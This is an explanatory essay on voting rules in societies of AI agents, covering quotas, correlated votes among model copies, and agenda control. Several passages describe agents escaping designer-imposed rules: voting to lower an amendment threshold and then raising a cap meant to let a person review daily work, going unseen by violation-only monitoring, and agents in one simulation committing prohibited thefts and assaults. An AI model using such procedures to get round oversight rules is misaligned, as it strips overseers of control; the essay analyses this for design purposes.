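# Voting rules in societies of AI agents, and whether the agents can amend the rules imposed on them

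## What does it mean for AI agents to amend a rule they were given?

An agent society is a group of AI agents that act repeatedly in a shared environment under common rules. Each agent runs on a large language model, a program that produces text, inside software that adds a memory of past events and tools for actions such as sending a message, moving, spending money or casting a vote. The agents usually take turns. On its turn, an agent receives a description of its situation and picks a tool, and the environment carries out the action. In some of these societies, the agents can also propose rules and vote on them, and the rules that pass then apply to the agents.

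*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) puts five agents in charge of a shared fishery for up to twelve rounds. In each round the agents choose how many fish to catch, talk, and may each propose one law, written as a short computer program. A law that wins a majority keeps running in later rounds. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) simulates something closer to a town, with ten agents, more than 40 locations and more than 120 tools, over fifteen days. Each agent has a log of events, a diary and a record of its relations with the others.

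Whether such groups count as societies is debatable. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) reserve the word for populations whose members pursue their own objectives, act autonomously, live under rules set by their host platform, and interact at a scale that produces patterns no single member explains. They argue that no AI agent society exists yet by that standard, and five agents sharing a fishery would not qualify. A looser definition is enough for studying voting, because even five voters can form majorities, outvote each other and deadlock.

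### Three kinds of rule

An imposed rule is one that the designers set before the agents start, not one that the agents adopt. "Rule" can mean different things in these systems, and whether the agents can change a rule depends on which kind it is.

Some rules are only sentences in the agents' instructions, the text that designers give the model before it acts. In Emergence World, the description of the stealing tool includes a warning that theft is a criminal act, but the tool still works, and an agent that uses it takes up to ten credits from its victim. Only the model's inclination to follow instructions can keep it from stealing.

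Other rules are written in a document that the agents may change by vote. Emergence World starts with a five-article constitution, and Article 1 contains the method for amending it. A proposal passes when at least 70% of all agents vote for it, counting the proposer as a yes.

The designers also build enforced limits into the software, and these hold whatever the agents vote or intend. In Emergence World, an agent can vote only while it is at the town hall, and the command fails anywhere else. Rehm's fishery also limits the content of laws. Its agents can vote to exile a member, but a checking program rejects or undoes any transfer that would create wealth from nothing. The program tests each proposed law on a copy of the world before the vote and checks the laws in force every round.

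Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, draws the same line with older terms from research on multi-agent systems: "regimentation" makes a violation impossible by construction, while "enforcement" detects violations and punishes them. (An enforced limit is regimentation in that usage, confusingly enough.)

One rule can exist in two of these forms at once. Suppose a constitution sets the threshold for amendments at 70%, and separate code counts the votes and compares the total with 70%. If the agents vote to change the threshold in the document to 50% but nobody changes the code, the code will still apply the 70% threshold to their next amendment vote.

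### Five agents and a spending cap

The vocabulary of voting is easier to learn on an example. Five agents, A to E, share a budget of computing time. Their designers have capped spending at 100 hours a day, but they have put the cap in a rulebook that the agents may amend, and the agents are about to vote on raising it. (An agent "wants" a higher cap here only in the thin sense that it votes for one.)

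A voting rule turns individual votes into a decision. The simplest kind is a single number, the quota, which is how many yes votes a change needs to pass. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) builds its theory on this kind of rule. If a change gets fewer votes than the quota, the status quo stays, meaning the rule already in force, which here is the cap of 100 hours. With five voters, a quota of three is a simple majority, and any larger quota is a supermajority.

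A supermajority rule favours the status quo. If raising the cap from 100 hours to 150 takes four votes out of five, the cap stays at 100 even when three agents vote to raise it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes this as a failure of neutrality, the requirement that a voting rule treat both options alike, but adds that it may sometimes be justified. Criminal juries, for example, are deliberately biased towards acquittal.

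A winning coalition is a set of voters whose yes votes are enough to pass a proposal, and a blocking coalition is a set whose refusal is enough to stop one. With *n* voters and a quota of *q*, any *n* − *q* + 1 voters can block a proposal. If the quota is three, it takes three of the five agents to raise the cap and three to prevent it. If the quota is four, any two can prevent it. Emergence World has ten agents and a 70% threshold, so a proposal needs seven yes votes to pass and four refusals block it.

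A quota of five requires unanimity, so each agent can stop the change alone. Every agent is then a veto player, a voter whose consent is needed for anything to pass. A rule can also grant a veto to a named agent. If changing the cap requires the consent of E, which keeps the accounts, then E can block a change even at a quota of three. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis 2002) uses the concept to compare governments. In the United States, the president, the House and the Senate are all veto players.

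The agenda determines which proposals come to a vote, in what order and against what alternative. Suppose A wants the cap as high as possible, B would accept raising it from the present 100 hours to as much as 180, C would accept up to 140, and D and E oppose any increase. The quota is three. If only A may draft proposals, and the others can only accept or reject them, A's best move is to propose 140, which passes with the votes of A, B and C. If only C may draft, and C likes 120 best, the cap goes to 120 with the same three votes. The result depends on who drafts, even though the voters and the quota are the same. Tsebelis points out that this power shrinks as change becomes harder. With a quota of four, D and E can block any increase, so it no longer matters who drafts the proposal.

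The last element is the amendment procedure, the rule for changing other rules and possibly itself. In the example, it might let any agent draft a change to the rulebook and require four votes to ratify the draft, which would make it a rule in force. The political economist Elinor Ostrom distinguished three levels of rules, and Ghoroghi applies her scheme to artificial agents. In the budget example, the agents spend hours under the cap at the lowest level. At the middle level they set the cap, and at the top level they decide how to make such decisions.

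### How a rule stops binding

The agents can escape the 100-hour cap in three ways. They can amend it by getting enough votes for a higher number. They can ignore it. If the cap is only written in a rulebook and no software cuts off the processors, an agent can run for 130 hours. Or they can change the amendment procedure first and then amend the cap.

Suppose A, B and C want 150 hours. Raising the cap takes four votes and they have only three, but the rulebook lets a simple majority change the voting thresholds. So they vote three to two to lower the threshold for cap changes from four votes to three, then vote three to two to raise the cap. D and E together could have blocked the increase under the original threshold, but they lose both votes, and no agent has broken a rule.

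Human voters have done much the same. Barbera and Jackson recount that until 2000, school bond and tax measures in California needed two thirds of the vote, while a ballot proposition to change this requirement needed only a simple majority. Proposition 39 lowered the requirement to 55% and passed with 53.4% of the vote, less than either the old threshold or the new one.

Ignoring a rule is different from amending it. In four of the five parallel worlds that Akkil and colleagues ran, agents committed at least some of the assaults, thefts or arson that their instructions prohibited. Nobody had voted to allow any of it. A designer can look for such violations in the logs, but an amendment leaves none, so a designer who monitored only for violations would judge a society compliant even if it had voted away its spending cap. The main subject here is amendment, whether direct or through the procedure,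 and disobedience is discussed only where it is relevant to the vote.

### From Condorcet to language models

Social choice theory is the study of how to combine individual votes, preferences or judgements into a collective decision. The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet found one of its central problems in 1785. If a third of a group prefers x to y to z, another third prefers y to z to x, and the rest prefer z to x to y, then two thirds prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x. Whatever the group picks, a majority would prefer another option. Kenneth Arrow, an American economist, showed in 1951 that the problem extends beyond majority voting, because no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options satisfies all of a short list of conditions that each look reasonable. For two options, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is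 the only rule that gives a result for every pattern of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and resolves a tie in favour of whichever option a voter shifts towards.

These results concern how well a voting rule works, and leave open how a group comes to have one. Buchanan and Tullock took up that question in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They saw an infinite regress, since choosing a voting rule is itself a collective choice and so needs its own rule, which must also be chosen. They ended the regress by assuming that everyone agrees on the rules under which they will later disagree. Barbera and Jackson instead asked which rules would survive a vote on their own replacement. This work was all about people, but from 2024 onwards researchers began to build societies of language-model agents that vote on their own rules. These include Project Sid, which the company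 Altera AI ran inside the game Minecraft, and later Emergence World. For these agents, the regress ends because the designers write the top rule in advance.

### Repairing a mistake or removing a safeguard

Whether it is good for agents to be able to change a rule depends on the rule. Tsebelis doesn't take a side in the case of governments, arguing that being able to change quickly is good when the status quo is bad, but stability is good when there is something worth keeping, such as established civil rights.

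*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) shows how an imposed rule can fail. Groups of six agents played a game in which each agent receives ten tokens a round and decides how many to put into a common pool, which the game multiplies and shares out equally. Some groups played under a fixed constitution, found by an automated search, that required everyone to contribute all ten tokens and punish anyone who gave less. Other groups started with a blank constitution and every ten turns voted on amendments by simple majority. The experiment measured stability with a score that combines productivity, survival and harm and has a maximum of about 0.60.

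The search had optimised the fixed constitution for a pool that multiplied contributions by 1.5. In that setting, groups under the fixed constitution scored 0.470 and self-governing groups scored 0.380. When the researchers cut the multiplier to 0.75, every token in the pool lost value, but the fixed constitution still required full contributions. Groups under it scored 0.477, compared with 0.536 for self-governing groups and 0.513 for agents with no constitution.

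This is decent evidence that fixed rules work less well over time, but weaker evidence that agents would improve them. The self-governing groups wrote their rules from scratch, so the experiments didn't test whether they would repair the bad constitution if given it. They also never proposed punishment in thirty runs across three environments, even though it accounted for much of the fixed constitution's effectiveness.

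However, letting agents amend a rule risks defeating the purpose it was meant to serve. The designers may have set the cap of 100 hours too low because they underestimated the workload, or they may have set it so that a person can review each day's work before the agents do more. An agent that wants more computing time has the same motive to vote yes in either case, and nobody can tell from the vote count which case it is.

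Ghoroghi offers a test for sorting such rules, adapted from Buchanan and Tullock, who weighed the harm people suffer from decisions made without their agreement against the time and effort of reaching agreement. A rule should be entrenched, meaning harder to amend than ordinary rules, when the worst harm from leaving it to the parties present exceeds the worst harm from rigidity and delay. Those who suffer from leaving it to the parties present are typically absent or do not exist yet. The budget example fits this test rather well. The people who pay for the computing time and the person who reviews the day's work have no vote among the five agents, so even a unanimous vote to raise the cap would lack their consent.

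## How does the number of votes required decide whether a rule can change?

The simplest way to entrench a rule is to raise its quota, *q*, the number of votes needed to change it. In a society of *n* agents, it takes *n* − *q* + 1 agents to block a change, so fewer are needed as the quota rises. In a society of ten, it takes five agents to block a change at a quota of six, four at seven, three at eight and one at ten.

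A high quota also makes a change hard to reverse. Suppose the quota is seven and seven of the ten agents vote to raise the spending cap. Repealing the increase also takes seven votes, but only three agents opposed it, so at least four of its supporters have to change their minds. With *n* agents and a quota of *q*, that minimum is 2*q* − *n*. A high quota therefore protects whichever rule is in force, whether the designers imposed it or the agents adopted it by amendment.

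### Why a supermajority favours the status quo

Under May's theorem, only majority rule meets all four of May's conditions. A supermajority requirement fails neutrality, the condition that the result must switch whenever every voter switches sides. If raising the cap takes seven votes out of ten, and six agents vote for it and four against, the cap stays. If all ten switch sides, the cap still stays. Even a quota of six slightly favors the status quo, because a five-five tie leaves the old rule in place. With an odd number of voters there are no ties, so a bare majority treats both options alike.

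One could remove the bias by requiring a supermajority on both sides, so that keeping the old rule also takes seven votes. Goodin and List (2006), in *Special majorities rationalized*, defend rules of this kind but concede that they often produce no decision. That is awkward for a spending cap, because some cap (or none) has to apply while the group is undecided. If the old cap applies in the meantime, the bias toward keeping it returns.

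The bias can disappoint more agents than it satisfies. If six of ten agents want a change, majority rule passes it and disappoints four, while a quota of seven blocks it and disappoints six. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more general result, the Rae-Taylor theorem, which shows that majority rule gives every voter the best expected result if each is equally likely to favour either option and all have the same amount at stake.

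Stakes are often unequal, though, which is the main argument for a higher quota. In *Amending the Constitution*, Dixon and Holden (2009) model voters who choose a quota before they know what they will want. A low quota risks what Dixon and Holden call oppression, where a majority gains a little from a change that harms the minority a lot, while a high quota lets a few voters block a change that would help many. In an example with five voters, simple majority is best when little is at stake, four votes out of five in a middle range, and unanimity when a bad outcome would be very harmful.

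### What a higher quota does to the odds

Suppose that each of ten agents independently supports a change with probability 0.6. The chance of exactly *k* yes votes is the number of ways to pick *k* agents out of ten, times 0.6 to the power *k*, times 0.4 to the power 10 − *k*. Adding these chances for every *k* from the number of votes required up to ten gives the chance that the change passes. It is about 0.63 when six votes are required, 0.38 for seven, 0.17 for eight and 0.006 for ten.

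So requiring one more vote makes a likely rule change unlikely. The way votes are counted also matters. Emergence World requires seven votes out of ten but counts the proposer as a yes, so a proposal needs only six votes from the other nine agents. Under the same assumptions, this raises the chance of passing from 0.38 to 0.48.

Designers usually write a quota as a fraction, such as two thirds, and the chance of passing a rule change under a given fraction changes as the society grows. The table shows this chance at a two-thirds quota for two levels of support.

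| Agents | Yes votes needed | Each supports with probability 0.6 | Each supports with probability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 67 | 0.09 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 667 | 0.000007 | 0.99 |

In a large group, the share of yes votes is usually close to each agent's probability of voting yes. If a change needs two-thirds of the votes and each agent has a 60% chance of voting yes, ten agents will often reach the required seven votes by chance, but a thousand will almost never reach 667. When the probability is above the quota, a small group may still reject the change by chance, but a large group is less likely to. List (2003), in *What is special about the proportion?*, states that for independent voters, the chance of reaching the quota tends to zero as the group grows if each voter's probability of voting yes is below the required fraction, and to one if it is above.

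Dixon and Holden (2011), in *Constitutional Amendment Rules*, call the first half of this the "denominator problem". They imagine a legislature with a two-thirds rule whose members vote by tossing a coin. A body of three passes an amendment half the time, a body of 12 about 19% of the time, and a body of 100 less than 1% of the time. Under a simple majority rule, the chance stays near 50% at any size, apart from rounding. Expected support in their example is 50%, well below the two-thirds quota, so the example can't show the reversal.

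Dixon and Holden also tested the idea on the constitutions of 41 US states, using 4,372 yearly observations. A lower house larger by one standard deviation was associated with 0.27 fewer amendments a year, about 15% below the average. This effect was weaker in states where a simple majority of the legislature is enough, as expected from the coin-toss argument. However, a cruder comparison of state totals showed a similar pattern that could easily be chance (p = 0.166). A 60% rule was also associated with a bigger drop in amendments than a two-thirds rule, which suggests that the states differ in ways the analysis doesn't capture. Dixon and Holden found little support for the separate explanation that larger bodies pass fewer amendments because they take longer to debate and bargain.

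If growth makes a fixed fraction stricter, a designer who wants to keep the original balance should lower the fraction. The 2009 paper calculates how much lower it should be for the United States. The Senate grew from 26 members to 100, so the two-thirds rule of 1789 would correspond to 59% by 2008. The number of states grew from 13 to 50, so three quarters would become 62%. The Equal Rights Amendment failed because only 35 states ratified it and the Constitution required 38, but at 62% it would have needed 31.

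If the vote concerns a matter of fact, such as whether a higher cap is safe, there is another argument for lowering the required fraction as the number of voters grows. List shows that, for independent voters of equal and constant reliability, the strength of the evidence depends on the margin between the two sides, not the proportion. A vote of 10 to 2 is as good a reason to believe the majority as a vote of 504 to 496, since both margins are eight. However, both arguments assume that voters are independent, and Dixon and Holden acknowledge that real legislators may not vote independently.

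### When the agents vote alike

Now suppose that the ten agents always vote the same way, with a probability of 0.6 of voting yes. A change then passes with probability 0.6 whether the quota is six or ten, so raising the quota gives the rule no extra protection. If the agents vote the same way half the time and independently the other half, the chance of passing is the average of the chances in those two cases.

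| Votes needed out of 10 | Always independent | As one half the time | Always as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Correlation between the agents' votes hardly affects the chance that a rule change passes by simple majority, but it makes a unanimous vote for the change about fifty times as likely. Designers who rely most on a high quota therefore lose the most protection if votes are correlated. Adding agents doesn't restore that protection. If a thousand agents all voted the same way half the time, the change would still pass a two-thirds quota with probability 0.30, compared with seven in a million if they voted independently.

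Copies of one language model may vote nearly as a bloc, even without communicating. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) explain in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* that when several agents run on the same model and receive the same question, each draws its answer from the same distribution. The draws are independent for any one question, but the distribution changes from question to question, and it changes in the same way for all the copies.

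A model might vote yes with probability 0.9 on five proposals out of eight, and with probability 0.1 on the other three. Its average support is 0.6, as before, but ten copies of it pass a change with probability 0.62 when seven votes are required and 0.58 when eight are required. Requiring unanimity lowers the probability to 0.22. Quotas short of unanimity make little difference here because each copy's vote on a given proposal is fairly predictable, so the outcome depends mainly on which proposals the model tends to favor.

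Fortuna and Bertalanič measure this with the correlation ρ between two agents' answers, which equals the variance of the model's probability across questions divided by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is its average. In the example ρ is 0.625. They convert it into an effective number of independent agents, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), which can never exceed 1/ρ. Ten copies in the example are worth about 1.5 independent voters, and a million are worth 1.6. (The effective number summarises how much the vote varies. It doesn't fix the chance of passing at each quota, which also depends on how the agents cluster.)

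The experiments used 13 open models in teams of up to 30 copies, on questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. As a team grew, the chance that at least one copy had the right answer rose by 5 to 20 percentage points. When the copies answered directly and voted, the team's accuracy barely rose.

Giving the agents different models makes their errors less correlated, but the correlation remains substantial. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models, which approved or rejected factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions. They estimated the correlation between the hidden scores behind the votes, separately for items that deserved approval and items that didn't. Repeated samples from one model had a median correlation of 1.00 and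 a mean of 0.84. For open models from different families, the correlation averaged about 0.6.

Several other studies support this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one set of tests and found that every pair gave the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. Models from the same developer agreed more, and so did more accurate models, which suggests that better models alone won't solve the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that a panel of nine different models is worth about 2.2 independent votes.

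*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) reports the most extreme figure. Zhang asked Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek separately each day whether to buy or sell large US stocks. When all three made a recommendation on the same stock in a calm market, they unanimously recommended buying 97% of the time, and Zhang counts them as 1.03 effective voters. This figure needs some care because models that nearly always recommend buying will be right together when a stock rises and wrong together when it falls, so their errors must be correlated. Still, a shared habit of approving proposals would make a high quota ineffective in the same way.

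Li and Hai also work out how quotas behave between the two extremes. In their model, each agent's score combines a component common to all agents with one of its own. As correlation approaches one, every quota passes a proposal with the probability of a single agent. For lower correlations, the chance of passing in a very large group is

Φ( (Φ⁻¹(*p*) − √(1 − ρ) × Φ⁻¹(τ)) / √ρ ),

where *p* is one agent's probability of voting yes, τ is the required fraction, ρ is now the correlation of the scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take *p* as 0.6 and ρ as 0.6, roughly the value for different model families. At a two-thirds quota a vast society would pass the change with probability 0.49, and at a 90% quota with probability 0.24. A quota still does something in a mixed society, then, but much less than the independent calculation promises, and adding agents doesn't make it stricter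 without limit.

This weakens the case for lowering the required fraction as a society grows. If the new agents are copies of the old ones, they add almost no independent votes, so lowering the fraction would remove protection that the new agents don't replace. Unanimous approval can also be weaker evidence of quality than a divided vote when agents err together more on bad proposals than on good ones, as Li and Hai show.

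These measurements all come from questions with a right answer or from stock prices, and votes on a society's own rules may behave differently. Agents in a society have their own memories, roles and holdings, which could lead copies to vote differently. Still, assuming that votes are independent is a poor default. A designer who sets a quota of eight because 0.17 looks safe should first check how often the agents disagree.

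### Which rules the agents cannot move

When a rule is a number, agents can disagree about how far to move it as well as whether to change it. The quota then determines a range of values that no vote can alter. *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* calls this range the core and illustrates it with seven legislators at points 1 to 7 on a line, each of whom prefers outcomes closer to their own point.

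The same applies to a spending cap. Suppose seven agents prefer caps of 100, 110, 120, 130, 140, 150 and 160 hours, the current cap is 120, and changing it takes five votes. The cap can't be raised, because only four agents want more than 120, and it can't be lowered, because only two want less. For the same reason, any cap from 120 to 140 would stay in place. With a quota of six, the range widens to 110 to 150. With a bare majority of four, it narrows to 130, the middle agent's preference.

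A wider range also makes the rule slower to change when the agents' views do. Suppose the workload grows. The two lowest agents still want 100 and 110, the third moves from 120 to 125, and the other four now want more than 160. With a quota of five, any increase needs the third agent's vote, so a cap of 120 can rise only to 125. A cap already at 130 stays there, although four of the seven agents want far more. With a quota of six, the agent at 110 can block any increase from 120 or 130.

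A quota protects a starting rule only if that rule lies inside the range of the agents' preferences. With the original preferences, even requiring unanimity would not protect a cap of 80, since all seven agents would vote to raise it to 100. This matters especially for imposed rules, because designers may impose a rule because they expect the agents to want something else.

Copies make the range collapse. If all seven agents prefer 130, the only stable cap is 130 at every quota from four to seven. The society will move any other cap there in one vote and then keep it. (With two issues on the table at once, such as a cap on hours and a cap on spending, a simple majority may leave no stable point at all, which makes the order of the votes important.)

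### Abstentions and quorums

The result also depends on whether the quota is a share of the agents who vote or of all eligible agents. Suppose a change needs two thirds support in a society of ten eligible agents, and six support it, two oppose it, and two don't vote. The change passes if the quota applies to those who voted, because 75% of them support it, but fails if it applies to all eligible agents, because only 60% do. In the second case, not voting has the same effect as voting no.

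Emergence World measures the required share of yes votes against all agents, and agents can vote only at the town hall, so an agent that is busy elsewhere has the same effect as one that votes against the change. If ten agents each support a change with probability 0.6, but each independently turns up only 80% of the time, the chance of at least seven yes votes falls from 0.38 to 0.14.

Vermeule (2007) argues in *Absolute Majority Rules* that requiring a majority of all eligible voters protects majorities against strategic behaviour by minorities. For example, if only the votes cast count, three agents who meet while the other seven are away can change a rule by two votes to one.

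A quorum, the minimum number of voters for a valid result, is another way to prevent this. *The case for supermajority requirements in referendums* (2023) argues that there is always a case for such a threshold. But a quorum can reward opponents for staying away. Suppose ten agents have a quorum of eight and decide by a simple majority of votes cast. Five vote yes, three vote no and two are absent, so the change passes. If one opponent had stayed away, only seven agents would have voted, and the change would have failed.

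## Can control of the agenda lead a group away from its starting rules?

A quota determines whether a proposal passes, but someone must first choose which proposals come to a vote and in what order. That choice matters most in a Condorcet cycle, where there is always a majority that prefers another option to the rule in force, though its members may change.

### Three votes to a worse rule

Suppose nine agents, in three teams of three, share 100 hours of computing time a day, and each agent votes for whatever gives its team more hours. A coordinator drafts every proposal but has no vote. The designers' rule is X, and the alternatives are a, b and z.

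| Rule | Team 1 | Team 2 | Team 3 | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30 | 30 | 40 | 0 |
| a | 40 | 35 | 20 | 5 |
| b | 55 | 10 | 25 | 10 |
| z | 20 | 20 | 35 | 25 |

Team 1 therefore ranks the rules in the order b, a, X, z. Team 2 ranks them a, X, z, b, and Team 3 ranks them X, z, b, a.

The coordinator first proposes replacing X with a, and Teams 1 and 2 vote for it. The coordinator then proposes replacing a with b, which Teams 1 and 3 support, and finally b with z, which Teams 2 and 3 support. After these three majority votes, every team has fewer hours than under X, and the coordinator has 25 hours. If the coordinator had proposed z at the start, all nine agents would have voted no.

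Each step gets exactly six votes. A quota of six lets the whole path through, and a quota of seven stops every step.

### Majority rule on two issues at once

I picked these rankings to make the path work, but the political scientist Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that preferences usually allow such a path when more than one issue is at stake. He treated each option as a point in a space of two or more dimensions, such as a cap on hours and a cap on dollars, and assumed that each voter prefers options closer to its ideal point. If every option loses to some other option in a majority vote, a chain of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. As Bhattacharya and Ciardiello (2026) note in *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations*, the chain can even end at a point that is worse for every voter than some other point.

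An unbeaten point is rare. Miller (2014) explains in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* that, with an odd number of voters, a point is unbeaten only if one voter's ideal lies there and the other voters pair off on exactly opposite sides of it.

Three agents are enough to show the effect. Agent A wants caps of 100 hours and $200, B wants 200 hours and $200, and C wants 150 hours and $300. Each weighs an hour and a dollar equally. The table shows how far each pair of caps is from each agent's ideal, and which agents vote for it over the pair in the row above.

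| Caps | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C | Yes votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 hours, $200 (start) | 50 | 50 | 100 | |
| 75 hours, $240 | 47 | 131 | 96 | A, C |
| 240 hours, $320 | 184 | 126 | 92 | B, C |
| 240 hours, $90 | 178 | 117 | 228 | A, B |

After three votes, each agent is more than twice as far from its ideal as it was at the start. This can't happen when the agents vote on only a single cap, because no alternative then beats the middle agent's preference.

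Votes can also lead towards stability. Bhattacharya and Ciardiello prove that a sequence of majority votes can lead from any starting point to an unbeaten point if it is the only unbeaten point, it lies inside the range of options rather than on the edge, and the number of voters is even and at least four. But someone has to propose the right steps, and a coordinator that gains from instability has no reason to do so.

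### How a supermajority limits cycles

A cycle among *k* options needs *k* winning coalitions, one for each comparison. An agent who belonged to all of them would prefer each option to the one before it all the way round the cycle, which no consistent ranking allows. So a cycle is possible only if the *k* coalitions have no member in common.

The Nakamura number is the smallest number of winning coalitions that have no member in common. Cycles are impossible when there are fewer options than this number. For *n* voters and a quota of *q*, *Bounds for the Nakamura number* (Freixas and Kurz, 2017) gives it as *n* / (*n* − *q*), rounded up. For nine agents choosing among rules, it is three at a quota of six, so even three rules can produce a cycle. At a quota of seven it is five, so four rules cannot produce a cycle however the agents rank them, but five can. If one agent has a veto, it belongs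 to every winning coalition, so no number of options can produce a cycle.

*Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives* (Greenberg, 1979) covers options that vary continuously, without gaps, across *m* issues. If voters have continuous preferences that favour compromises over extremes, some option is certain to be unbeaten exactly when the quota is more than *m* / (*m* + 1) of the voters. The quota must therefore exceed two thirds for two issues and three quarters for three.

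The required quota rises quickly with the number of dimensions. Dividing a fixed budget among nine agents is a choice in eight dimensions, since eight shares can vary and the ninth is the remainder. The quota must then exceed eight of the nine votes, so the vote must be unanimous. Agents that write their own proposals can also keep adding options and issues, which makes it hard for a designer to choose a safe quota in advance.

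These are worst-case figures, and lower quotas often work. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) gives conditions under which no alternative can beat the average voter's favourite option at a quota of 64%, even with several issues. Roughly, opinions must be most common around a single centre and grow rarer away from it, rather than form separate camps. Miller found an unbeaten point with a quota of only 230 in two simulated legislatures of 435 members, one of which was split into two camps.

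As with a single cap, though, the unbeaten option need not be the designers' rule.

### Would a different ballot help?

The coordinator's power came from the order of the votes, so the designers might ask the agents to rank all four rules on one ballot. If a rule earns three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third, x wins with 18 points, followed by a with 15, b with 12 and z with 9.

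Now suppose the coordinator removes z from the ballot before the vote. With three rules left, each agent gives two points to its first choice, one to its second and none to its third, and X, a and b tie at nine points each. The result changes even though no agent prefers z to X. The coordinator no longer controls the order of voting, but it can still affect the result by choosing which rules are on the ballot.

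Arrow's theorem shows that, with three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions: unanimous preferences are respected, no single voter dictates the result, and the ranking of any two options depends only on how voters rank those two. The points method fails the last condition. Pairwise majority voting meets it but can produce a cycle instead of a consistent ranking.

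The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, shows that if a voting method has three or more possible outcomes and involves no chance, either one voter dictates the result or some voter can sometimes do better by misreporting its ranking. In this example, two agents on Team 1 can easily exploit the points method by ranking a first and X last. Then a beats X by 17 points to 16, which they prefer.

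Neither theorem covers a yes-or-no vote on one proposal, because it has only two outcomes. Majority rule works well there, and an agent that cares only about that decision can't gain by voting against its own preference. But the coordinator's three yes-or-no votes together choose among four rules, so the problems the theorems describe return. In the first vote, an agent that cares about the final rule may have good reason to vote against whichever of the two rules it prefers.

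### Voters who look ahead

Sensible agents can partly protect themselves from the three-step path by foreseeing that it leads to z and refusing to start. How well this works depends on whether the coordinator has to announce its proposals in advance.

Suppose the agenda setter announces the order a, b, z and has to keep to it. The agents can reason backwards. If b passes, z will beat it, so the second vote is in effect a choice between a and z. Teams 1 and 2 prefer a, so they reject b, and z then loses to a as well. Knowing this, Teams 1 and 2 accept a in the first vote, and the society keeps a.

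The coordinator can do better by announcing b and then a. If the agents reject b, X will face a and lose, so the first vote is in effect between b and a. Teams 1 and 3 choose b, which then beats a. The society ends with b even though Teams 2 and 3 both prefer X to it. Still, no announced order can lead to z. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed in 1984 that a fixed agenda can't reach an option that the starting rule "covers". The starting rule covers an option if it beats that option in a majority vote and everything that beats the starting rule also beats that option. X covers z.

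That protection disappears if the coordinator can choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) works through a case with the same pattern of preferences and three rounds of voting. In the last round, the coordinator will propose the best rule for itself that can pass: a if X is in force, b if a is in force, and z if b is in force. If X is in force with two rounds left, the group ends up with b; if a is in force, it ends up with z. The first vote, between X and a, therefore decides whether the final rule is b or z. Teams 2 and 3 prefer z to b, so they vote for a, even though a is the worst rule for Team 3.

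The result is again z, as it was when the agents considered only the current vote. All nine would be better off if they agreed to reject everything. But Team 2 gains from accepting a in the last round, whatever it promised earlier, and promises are not binding in the model.

More generally, Ali and colleagues prove that a setter with enough rounds gets its favourite rule from any starting point if and only if every other rule has an alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer to it. This condition usually fails on a single issue. For example, a setter that wants a very high cap can't raise a cap that already lies between the middle agent's ideal and its own. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, shows that the condition almost always holds when there are three or more issues and preferences are based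 on distance. A setter that can't move one cap may therefore succeed by bundling it with other matters, even ones already settled to its liking.

A quota of seven protected X only because the coordinator had to choose among four rules. If the coordinator can propose any division of the hours, it can take the hours of two agents, give a small share to each of the other seven and keep the rest. The seven gain, so they vote yes. By repeating this with different agents, the coordinator can take hours from all nine in five rounds, and Ali and colleagues show that voters who look ahead can't prevent this. The number of rounds is again *n* / (*n* − *q*), rounded up, so a quota of eight only extends the process to nine rounds. Requiring unanimity prevents it, because the coordinator then can't take anything from an agent without that agent's vote.

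These results depend on a deadline, such as a vote that must settle tomorrow's budget by midnight. Ali and colleagues point to other models without a last round, in which endless chances to reconsider constrain the setter severely. They also assume that voters can predict everyone's later moves, which is a lot to ask of any voter. (Looking ahead becomes harder still when a proposal would change the voting rule itself.)

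### Why legislatures seem more stable

Human legislatures mostly don't look chaotic, though they ought to if a series of majority votes can lead to any outcome. Miller writes that their decisions appear "quite predictable and stable" and describes two lines of explanation.

One safeguard is a procedural rule that each proposal may change only one thing. Under that rule, the starting caps of 150 hours and $200 in the earlier example are safe, because no change to either cap has more than one supporter. Only B wants more hours, only A wants fewer, only C wants a higher spending cap, and nobody wants a lower one. The path away from the starting caps began with a package that changed both at once. Legislatures commonly have rules of this kind, as well as committees and second chambers that narrow what can pass.

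The other is the pattern of preferences. Miller measures how far outcomes can wander with the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every line splitting the voters' ideal points in half. A single vote can move the outcome farther from the yolk's centre by at most twice the yolk's radius. When the yolk is small, moving the outcome a long way from the centre therefore takes many votes, with large jumps from one side to the other. In simulations with several hundred voters, the radius was about a quarter of what it was in most small groups. Experiments with human voters also tend to end fairly near the centre.

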